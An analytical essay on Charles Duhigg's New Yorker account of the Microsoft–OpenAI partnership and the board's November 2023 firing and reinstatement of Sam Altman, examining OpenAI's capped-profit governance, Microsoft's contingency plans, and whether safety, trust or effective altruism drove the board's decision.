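# Charles Duhigg's account of OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety mission

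## OpenAI's structure in 2023 and the article about it

"The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI" is an article by the American journalist Charles Duhigg, which The New Yorker published on 1 December 2023. Two weeks earlier, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days after the firing, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving. The board ran a charity that controlled a business in which Microsoft had reportedly invested $13 billion. It had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would benefit humanity, regardless of the effect on investors.

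The firing was the hardest test of that arrangement up to then. Duhigg told the story mainly from the side of Microsoft, the company with the most money at stake, so his article is good evidence of how its executives saw the board but weaker evidence of what the board was trying to do.

### How Duhigg came to write it

Duhigg shared in the Pulitzer Prize that The New York Times won in 2013 for explanatory reporting on Apple and other technology companies. He also wrote *The Power of Habit* (2012), a bestseller about how routines form and change.

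For about six months, Duhigg had been reporting on Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Mira Murati, his counterpart at OpenAI, and on how the two companies turned OpenAI's language models into the Copilots, the AI assistants in Word, Excel and other Microsoft programs. He was wrapping the piece up when the firing came, according to *An Open(AI) Marriage* in the newsletter NextDraft. Someone at Microsoft phoned him that Friday and told him to look at the internet. He then had a week and a half to find out what had happened and rewrite the whole story.

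The rewrite affected the article's sourcing. Duhigg's interviews with Scott and Murati date largely from before the crisis, when both were explaining a product strategy they were proud of. For the board's side, he relied mostly on unnamed people who knew its thinking, plus one on-the-record sentence from a director, Helen Toner. He had half a year of access for the pages on the Copilots and about ten days for those on the firing.

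The New Yorker (2023) also ran a short question-and-answer with Duhigg, which is the best source for his own opinion. His article relies on scenes and quotations from other people, so readers often have to guess where he stands. In the interview, he calls OpenAI lucky to have Microsoft as an ally, which he considers the reverse of the usual view. He attributes the firing to personal distrust of Altman, not to a dispute over safety. He offers no evidence for either claim in the interview, and he was speaking soon after the events.

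### From charity to capped profit

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk left the board in February 2018 and stopped funding the work, just as the cost of computing was climbing. OpenAI's leaders now thought they needed billions of dollars, but a charity cannot raise money by selling shares. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI staff, puts the total the charity raised from donors at $130.5 million.

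Their answer was a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) announced in March of that year. The nonprofit's board controlled it, with the nonprofit acting as general partner, which manages a limited partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, who could share in the returns but did not run the business. Each of them signed papers, headed by a large purple warning box, accepting that the company's obligation to its founding principles came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". By 2023 the main operating company was OpenAI Global, LLC, and most investors held their stakes through a holding company, but the nonprofit's board was still in control.

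OpenAI called the new arm a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a limit on returns in advance, and anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. For the first round the cap was 100 times the sum invested. Suppose an investor put in $10 million. The most that investor could ever receive was $1 billion. If the investor's share of the returns came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would take the last $500 million. If it came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing from that share. (KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, ran an account of the crisis in which the surplus went back into the company; OpenAI's own announcement sends it to the nonprofit.)

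A cap that high matters only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history. OpenAI's founders thought it might, and wanted most of that wealth to go to the public. But Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire, a technology news site, found the email among the filings in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Hood expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing to OpenAI, and the cap did not apply to those sales.

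The rule that mattered more from day to day was in the operating agreement between the for-profit arm and its investors. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, a business analysis from the weekend of the crisis, reproduces the passage. The company's duty to the mission and to the charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and investors had to accept that the company might never make a profit. The contract therefore allowed a director to hold back a lucrative product because it seemed dangerous.

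Duhigg describes this duty correctly but attributes his quotation to the wrong document. He writes that OpenAI's "charter" instructed the directors to govern so that "the nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Those words are not in the charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, where OpenAI wrote instead that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A later edit cannot explain the difference, because the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the charter unchanged since at least March 2019. The words do appear in a list of safeguards in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023. Duhigg probably took them from OpenAI's web page about its structure, which described the safeguards in much the same way.

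The slip does little harm to his argument, since both texts put humanity first. But the charter never mentions investors, while in the line Duhigg quoted they are the people who must give way. The directors' legal obligations came from a third text, the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and rule out private gain. Investors could not sue the board for neglecting their profits, but Hedley and colleagues stress that the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the nonprofit's purpose.

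The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) quotes OpenAI's statement that the six directors would make this decision, and that Microsoft's licences covered only "pre-AGI technology". On paper, the charity's directors could therefore cut off OpenAI's largest investor from what might be the company's most valuable technology by voting that it was AGI. Duhigg leaves out this exception, writing that Microsoft has the right to commercialise OpenAI's inventions "past and future".

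The directors' power to end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI may have been limited. Willison points out that the charter's definition of AGI is too loose to settle a contract. He cites a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, about an undisclosed agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft made in 2023. The agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. If the report is accurate, the directors could not have ended Microsoft's rights on scientific judgement alone, and they had much less discretion than OpenAI's public description suggested. The AGI exception to Microsoft's rights lapsed in April 2026.

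### Six directors, four votes

*Non-profit motives*, a press article from November 2023, names the six people who held these powers that month. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

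The bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members by written consent, without a meeting or a warning to the person concerned. The same majority could dismiss the chief executive. The board had six members, so removing Altman required four votes. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to support his removal, so the plan needed Sutskever and all three outside directors, and all four supported it.

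Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left the board during 2023. Had they stayed, the board would have had nine members, and those four votes would have been one short of a majority. Willison, in an earlier commentary on the crisis, explained that the remaining directors had been unable to agree on replacements. The departures also meant that half the board now worked for the company it was supposed to oversee. In his Senate testimony, Altman had described the board as majority independent, by which OpenAI meant that most directors held no equity.

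### What Microsoft had for its money

Microsoft had no seat on this board. It invested $1 billion in 2019, agreed to put in up to $2 billion more in March 2021, and announced a further $10 billion in January 2023. Together these make up the reported $13 billion. Duhigg writes that Microsoft had still not handed over billions of the pledged money when the crisis began, and that part of the investment was credit for Azure, its cloud computing service. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's cloud supplier and received a licence to the technology. Stratechery describes the licence as perpetual and covering source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for everything short of AGI.

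Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it did have a say in some major decisions. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so it held an effective veto. Duhigg wrote before these papers became public, and his account of Microsoft as an investor that simply put up with an odd structure omits this protection. But the decisions GeekWire lists do not include hiring or firing the chief executive. Microsoft had no means of stopping the board from dismissing Altman, and the directors did not consult it.

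Duhigg's figure for Microsoft's holding also needs correcting. He writes at one point that Microsoft "owned nearly half" of the for-profit arm and at another, more cautiously, that it had "effectively" received a 49% stake. In December 2023, shortly after the article appeared, Microsoft told reporters that it owned no part of OpenAI and was entitled only to a share of profit distributions. Microsoft had a reason to say this, since competition regulators had started asking about the partnership, and some, including Stratechery, called it a minority owner. Yet the known terms fit Microsoft's description fairly well. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes the deal as a promise of a portion of future profits, capped at 100 times Microsoft's initial investment, which on $1 billion would be $100 billion. The 49% is best read as a claim on profits up to a limit,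 without the votes that a shareholder of that size would normally have. Microsoft received conventional stock only in the October 2025 restructuring, which gave it roughly 27% of the new company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The five days

At noon in California on Friday 17 November 2023, the board told Altman that he was fired and named Murati interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, resigned within hours. On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave unless the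 board resigned and Altman returned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a board of three: D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

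## How Duhigg portrays the board and Microsoft

Duhigg's account of those five days opens at Microsoft, where Nadella is in a meeting when an OpenAI executive phones to warn him that the board is about to announce Altman's firing. According to court papers that GeekWire examined, the caller was Murati, and she reached Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Readers therefore first see the board through Microsoft's shock, and Duhigg stays close to Microsoft's point of view for most of the story.

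### The directors

Duhigg calls the board an "odd mixture" of professors, nonprofit leaders and entrepreneurs, some of whom had few accomplishments in technology, yet it could "lock up the technology and throw away the key". He counts this arrangement among the "oddities" Microsoft was willing to tolerate. OpenAI's founders had presented the board's control as a safeguard for the whole project, but the article makes it seem more like a talented supplier's quirk that is harmless until the board uses it.

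The remark about accomplishments is only partly fair. It does not fit the three co-founders or D'Angelo, and fits McCauley poorly. Toner's background in AI policy was unusual for a software company's board but useful for a board with a duty to humanity. Duhigg judges the directors by what a business needs, much as Microsoft did.

In his sharpest line about the directors, Duhigg writes in his own voice that it is hard to say whether they were "more terrified of sentient computers or of Altman going rogue". The joke gives them two possible motives, both fears. A director could also have believed, less dramatically, that a board cannot supervise a chief executive whose word it doubts. Duhigg quotes an unnamed source who argues something close to this, that the board had to "make sure AI benefits all of humanity" and needed to be able to hold Altman accountable to do so.

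### Two ideas of safety

Duhigg writes at length about Microsoft's approach to AI safety, which is to test a product, release it carefully and correct it as people use it. He gives a few paragraphs to the board's approach, which is to have someone who can stop the company or remove its chief executive.

Scott explains Microsoft's reasoning. As the investment newsletter Equity Mates summarised it, AI could be a great equaliser for billions of people who have never learned to get much out of a computer, but only if they grow used to it in boring settings such as a word processor. On this view, putting a Copilot into Word is part of both the safety plan and the business plan, because users learn what the system gets wrong while Microsoft sees how they use it.

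Before a release, a "red team" attacks the system to try to make it produce something harmful. People also grade the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. Microsoft adds hidden instructions to what a user types, telling the model what to refuse and how to reply. The company then lets in a limited group of users, watches what happens, fixes what it can and widens access.

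Duhigg illustrates the difficulty with the example of asking DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for a picture of empty supermarket shelves. The request contains no violence, nudity or insult, so a filter for those would let it through. But a realistic image could pass for a news photograph and set off panic buying. Engineers can't guard against that use until someone imagines it or sees it in a trial.

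This supports a strong argument for Microsoft's approach, which Duhigg makes mostly through scenes. Many harms from AI products are, like the empty shelves, specific, hard to predict and fixable once someone notices them. Directors who meet a few times a year will not find them. They can delay a product or dismiss the person in charge of it, but they cannot make it better. Their power is also so drastic that they can hardly ever use it. When OpenAI's board used it, most of the company's staff came close to moving to Microsoft. By the board's own standard, that would have been a terrible outcome, because Microsoft's directors answer to shareholders and have no special duty to humanity.

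Duhigg seems to accept much of this argument. In his New Yorker interview, he said OpenAI was lucky to have Microsoft as an ally because Microsoft "knows how to make stuff actually happen". He added that the product they were building helps with word processing and was not about to overthrow humanity.

However, the article only briefly addresses a limit of testing. A red team can find that a model does something dangerous, but someone must then decide whether to hold the model back and lose the sales. Under Microsoft's approach, that decision falls to executives who want the sales. Duhigg portrays Scott as a patient man who wants to introduce AI slowly, but the court papers show that the partners were less patient. Murati's notes from 2022 record that the goal OpenAI's staff cited most was $100 million in revenue. According to GeekWire, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed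 to see that figure to justify the next investment. In January 2023, when Altman asked Nadella when to start charging for ChatGPT, Nadella replied that "sooner is best". This doesn't prove that Microsoft skipped a safety test, but it does show why someone without a stake in the revenue might need the power to block a release.

The two approaches also depended on each other more than Duhigg's contrast suggests. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that the directors heard the committee had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the largest experiment in learning from users, without telling Toner or McCauley, who found out from screenshots on Twitter. Altman said ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that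 the board had been discussing a chat product for months. A board can act as a last check on product testing only if it knows which products are being released and what the testers concluded.

### Plans A, B and C

On a video call soon after the firing, Microsoft's executives outlined three plans, which The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, reproduced from the article. Plan A was to support Murati as interim chief executive and work with her to persuade the board to reverse its decision, "or at least explain its rash move". Plan B was to use Microsoft's leverage, including the billions it had pledged but not yet paid, to help restore Altman and replace directors. Plan C was to hire Altman and his most talented colleagues and in effect rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft.

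Plan A failed because the directors would not explain themselves. Nadella had already phoned D'Angelo, who told him only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", the same words as in the public announcement. OpenAI's employees got little more. Duhigg reports, citing people who knew the directors' thinking, that the directors felt bound by confidentiality. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* recounts from the article that the four of them had planned the firing in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to prevent it if he found out. Secrecy made the firing possible, but it left nobody outside the board ready to defend it, including Murati, whom they needed most and who had less than a day's notice.

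Duhigg tells this part of the story as a series of blunders, which is reasonable on the evidence he had. A board without its own money or staff has to persuade people, and these directors barely tried. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Nadella was still complaining that he had never received a specific explanation. According to The American Bazaar's report on his testimony, Microsoft first worried that the board had discovered fraud, a security risk or some other serious wrongdoing.

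The article shows Microsoft's view of the directors most plainly in its account of Plan B. Someone close to the executives' conversation told Duhigg that the executives wanted to "put some adults in charge". The remark is anonymous, but Nadella said much the same under oath. He called the old board's handling of the firing "amateur city" and said OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity". Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella had suggested as directors had a safety background. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, according to GeekWire.

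It is less clear how far Microsoft went in using its money as a threat. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) repeated a Forbes report that other investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. The text messages GeekWire quotes contain no such threat. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He had, however, openly called for changes to OpenAI's governance on the Monday of the crisis, saying that "surprises are bad". *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) noted that he left open whether Microsoft wanted directors of its own.

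The messages show Microsoft helping to choose the new board. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman, whom the old board had just fired, asked Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, what they thought of possible directors. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella opposed both Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

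GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto". That fairly describes what happened to Greene and Gordon, but Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought Summers "too risky", and Summers joined anyway. None of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft put forward was among the first three directors. When asked in court what options Microsoft would have had if OpenAI had ignored its suggestions, Nadella said "None." Still, Altman asked the three executives whether they could "live with" his proposed board before he accepted it. After the deal, Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, welcomed a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat, which it had given up by July 2024, when Fortune published the commentary *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be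 observing OpenAI's board meetings* (Meyer, 2024).

Plan C was further along than outsiders could see in 2023. On the Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", and its papers were ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's employees would cost about $25 billion, mostly to match the pay and shares they would be leaving behind. According to Atkins, Nadella acknowledged offering as much as $29 billion. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Courthouse News reported that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting their own company.

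The article presents the plans as fallbacks, each to be tried if the one before it fails. Microsoft appears from the documents to have pursued Plans B and C together. When Nadella announced on Sunday night that Altman was coming to Microsoft, he also said that the company remained "committed to our partnership with OpenAI", and two days later he was vetting directors for OpenAI's board. Plan C probably helped Plan B more than the billions Microsoft had not yet paid. Once Microsoft had offered jobs, OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to leave, and the directors faced the prospect of governing a company with no staff.

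### Whose voices the article carries

The article's anonymous sources include the board's defenders, most of the people who describe Microsoft's plans and anger, and someone on Altman's side who concedes that Altman had been "ham-fisted" but denies that he manipulated anyone. Anonymity alone therefore does not bias the article. Microsoft has the advantage because readers get to know its people, including what Scott believes and why, but learn very little about the personalities of the directors who fired Altman.

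After Nadella's call with D'Angelo, Duhigg writes of Nadella that "surely he should have been consulted on such a decision". Duhigg doesn't put the sentence in quotation marks or add "Nadella thought". Novelists convey a character's thoughts this way, and it works well in a scene, but a hurried reader will take the complaint for the magazine's own judgement. The same is true of "rash move" in the description of Plan A. Both phrases presuppose that the board owed Microsoft a consultation or an explanation, but the documents that set up the for-profit arm required neither.

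The executives also had a great deal to lose. In January 2023, Smith sent Microsoft's directors a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's report of the trial. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency" on OpenAI by leaving so much of the core development to it. When Duhigg reports that the episode seemed "mind-bogglingly stupid" within Microsoft, he is giving the opinion of the company it threatened most, though the executives may still be right that the board acted foolishly.

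The opening of a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) shows how Microsoft was explaining the crisis internally. Scott sent the message on the Sunday morning to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's communications chief, and others. He offered to help with a timeline and wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam". Sutskever did report to Altman as an employee, but he also sat on the board that Altman reported to. By calling Altman his boss, Scott presented a board decision as a quarrel between a manager and a subordinate. Duhigg's account of the dispute centres on Toner rather than Sutskever, but it shares Scott's basic assumption that the trouble was personal.

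Duhigg gives some space to dissenters, including Toner in one sentence, anonymous defenders of the board, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who defends the firing as a matter of accountability. Mitchell adds balance because she is independent of both companies and speaks on the record. But her objection follows a long, sympathetic account of how Microsoft makes AI safe, and nobody on the board's side sets out an alternative in similar detail. Duhigg does not discuss effective altruism, which other commentators were blaming at the time.

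### How the press summarised it

Most news outlets ignored the part of the article that had taken Duhigg six months. Business Insider's *We now have more details on what the heck happened at OpenAI* led with Altman's attempt to remove Toner and highlighted the nickname that people at Microsoft had given the crisis, the "Turkey-Shoot Clusterfuck". The Decoder presented the firing as a boardroom power struggle. It also attributed to Toner a remark that Duhigg had quoted from an anonymous source, that Altman was now "on notice that people are watching". Ars Technica reported Microsoft's three plans and the "mind-bogglingly stupid" verdict, but it also found some support in the article for the idea that the board needed to hold Altman accountable.

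Newsletters focused more on Microsoft. NextDraft said the article was "not about the hiring/firing stuff" but had to start with it. Equity Mates gave Scott's hopes for AI more space than any of the news reports did, and its writer found it "mind-blowing" that nobody had warned Nadella. Duhigg's opening invites a similar reaction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, thought the same article vindicated the directors. He wrote that commentators had spent two weeks looking for hidden motives and dismissing the board's own explanation, that Altman had not been candid. He called Duhigg's reporting the first direct insight into the directors' thinking since their original statement, and thought it was consistent with the simple theory that they had meant what they said.

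## Whether the board fired Altman over safety, trust or effective altruism

Duhigg drew a less flattering conclusion than Marcus did. In his interview with The New Yorker, he said the directors "just disliked" Altman and felt that he was manipulating them. He rejected the story that people at OpenAI thought Altman was moving too fast and taking too many risks, saying "there was no debate over an issue such as safety."

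The directors said instead that they fired Altman because they could not pursue the mission under a chief executive they could not hold to account. In her one sentence on the record, Toner said the board's focus throughout was "to fulfill our obligation to OpenAI's mission".

Altman's allies blamed effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Parts of the movement treat advanced AI as a threat to humanity. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager who advised Altman after the firing, has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup.

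Duhigg writes in the article that the unhappy directors thought OpenAI's mission required them to watch for AI becoming too dangerous, and that they believed they could not do so with Altman in place. By this account, the directors cared about trust partly because they cared about safety, a connection Duhigg left out of the interview.

### The quarrel over Toner's paper

Duhigg's main example of the distrust is a quarrel from October 2023. Toner had co-written a paper for her Georgetown research centre on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise about AI. Duhigg writes that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI for "stoking the flames of AI hype". It also compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, which had delayed releasing its chatbot. Altman confronted Toner, who defended the paper but later apologised to the board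 for not anticipating how people might read it.

Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some concluded that he had falsely claimed they wanted her gone. According to a December 2023 New York Times report, he told directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, but McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. A person familiar with the board's discussions told Duhigg that Altman had been playing directors off against each other in this way for years.

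Altman's defender in the article conceded only that Altman had been "ham-fisted". The person described the wider disagreements as "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and thought some directors were daunted by their responsibilities, saying that "everybody takes on, like, ten insanity points" with every step towards AGI. In March 2024, Altman said he could have handled the dispute "with more grace and care", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

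The board was "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman by the time of the quarrel, Toner said in remarks reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, and she thought the press had overplayed the paper. The quarrel probably mattered because it concerned the outside directors' own words, so they could check the complaint by talking to each other. Most of the complaints about Altman had reached them second-hand.

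### The article's silence on effective altruism

Duhigg's article never mentions effective altruism. He comes closest when he says that manipulativeness, which he calls common among technology chief executives, irritated directors with backgrounds in academia or nonprofits.

Two of the four directors who fired Altman had ties to the effective altruism movement. Toner had worked at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and at Open Philanthropy, which was one of the movement's largest funders and the main early funder of her centre at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in its early years, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, the year Toner joined. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sutskever and D'Angelo had no publicly known ties of this kind, although D'Angelo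 sat on the board of the software company Asana with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor.

Other publications put effective altruism at the centre of the story. On 22 November 2023, The Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI". Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors had made a religion of effective altruism and could have delayed AI's benefits to the world.

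The theory also circulated among Duhigg's main characters. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, told Nadella that the firing might be due to "effective-altruism craziness", according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whose investigation of Altman appeared in The New Yorker in April 2026. They also report that Lehane helped build the public case for Altman's return while pressing him to wage an aggressive social-media campaign. Some of the people blaming effective altruism were therefore trying to get Altman his job back.

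The coup theory is wrong about who organised the firing. The plan needed four votes, and only two of the directors had ties to effective altruism. Toner testified that the plan began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) report on the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

A weaker version of the theory is more plausible. Directors who have spent years thinking about whether AI could kill everyone may be more willing than others to risk a valuable company. During the crisis, The New York Times reported that Toner had told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Reuters reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. But a director could have reached either position without effective altruism, because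 OpenAI had promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

By leaving out effective altruism, Duhigg avoids treating the directors' associations as proof of their motives and repeating an accusation that Altman's side was promoting. But his readers never learn why Toner and McCauley took AI's dangers so seriously, and they get no help judging the accusation, which many had already read elsewhere. Instead, he draws a vague contrast between nonprofit people and business people, which makes the directors look naive about how chief executives normally behave.

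### What OpenAI's executives and lawyers concluded

The day after the firing, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board's decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything involving the company's finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Duhigg quotes the memo, which fits his own view well. However, Lightcap was one of Altman's executives, and he was both passing on what he had learned and trying to calm a company in revolt.

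Shear is a better witness on this point because the board had chosen him. When he became interim chief executive, he wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". They are therefore very unlikely to have fired Altman to stop a particular product.

The board that took over in November hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions in March 2024. They attributed the firing to a loss of trust and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Nor, they concluded, had the directors acted because of OpenAI's finances or how fast it was developing its technology. They also noted that the directors who fired Altman had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without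 giving him a chance to respond.

Other findings favoured the directors. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement, in which they said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The last phrase means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him; the lawyers did not say that the dismissal was unjustified.

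D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was on the board that now unanimously backed Altman. He had either changed his mind or decided that OpenAI had no better choice. Toner and McCauley had not changed their minds, and said in a joint statement quoted by Techlife News that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

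Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. People involved told Farrow and Marantz that the firm wrote no report and briefed only Summers and Taylor, orally. According to a person close to the inquiry, this was partly on the advice of the two directors' personal lawyers. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that it seemed designed to limit transparency. An OpenAI employee interviewed for the inquiry said that the investigators cared about the days of the crisis and not about "the history of his integrity".

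Taylor replied that the review was "thorough and independent" and that the oral briefings made a written report unnecessary. The critics are anonymous, and some of the lawyers involved also defended the process. Still, OpenAI's summary of about 800 words is weak grounds for ruling out safety as a reason for the firing, especially if the investigators spent much of their time looking for clear crimes, as Farrow and Marantz report.

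### The safety approvals and Sutskever's memos

Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024 on a podcast, The TED AI Show. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had made the board's job very difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". For example, she said, he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She also said that on several occasions he gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

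Taylor told the podcast that he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", and pointed to WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not motivated the firing. This did not really answer Toner, who was saying that the directors could not believe what their chief executive told them about safety checks, not that the board had judged a product dangerous.

Later reporting added details about the three GPT-4 changes, only one of which had safety approval. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025, reported that Altman himself had told the board all three were approved, and that Toner learned otherwise by asking for proof. Farrow and Marantz date this to December 2022 and say the two most controversial features lacked approval. One let users "fine-tune" the model (train it further for a particular task), and the other deployed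 it as a personal assistant.

As McCauley left that meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required joint safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. The episode complicates Duhigg's contrast between a careful Microsoft and an erratic board.

None of these lapses caused a security crisis, and Altman's critics could be giving them more weight in hindsight. But the directors were worried about them well before the firing. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, emailed board members that the company was putting products and revenue first, "with alignment and safety coming third". McCauley wrote to the other directors that they should increase their scrutiny. The board knew that people at OpenAI had been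 arguing about safety, though Duhigg may be right that no such argument decided the vote.

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever sent the three outside directors secret memos making the case against Altman. They contained about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with his own commentary. Some of the images were photographs of screens, apparently taken by phone so that the company would not notice, and he sent the memos as disappearing messages. One memo opens with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour, the first of which is "Lying". In the memos, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about safety procedures.

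Farrow and Marantz reviewed the memos and found no single decisive piece of evidence. Many of the alleged deceptions were ordinary office matters, such as offering the same job to two people. Sutskever nevertheless connected them to OpenAI's purpose, concluding that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". He told another director that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button".

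In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in the memos had come from Murati, and he acknowledged relying on second-hand knowledge. Murati told Farrow and Marantz that everything she had shared was accurate. But WilmerHale's criticism that the directors acted without a full inquiry is stronger because they relied so heavily on material from one executive, whom they then made interim chief executive.

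Altman disputes much of this. He told Farrow and Marantz that he had tended, especially early in his career, "to be too much of a conflict avoider". That could explain why he told different people what each wanted to hear, but it is a weaker explanation for a false statement about what a safety committee had approved.

### What the witnesses said under oath

Testifying in the 2026 trial, Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, and said no single action had led to the firing, according to Robertson and Lopatto. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that the board fired Altman in a sudden panic, or over a quarrel about a paper that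 was only weeks old.

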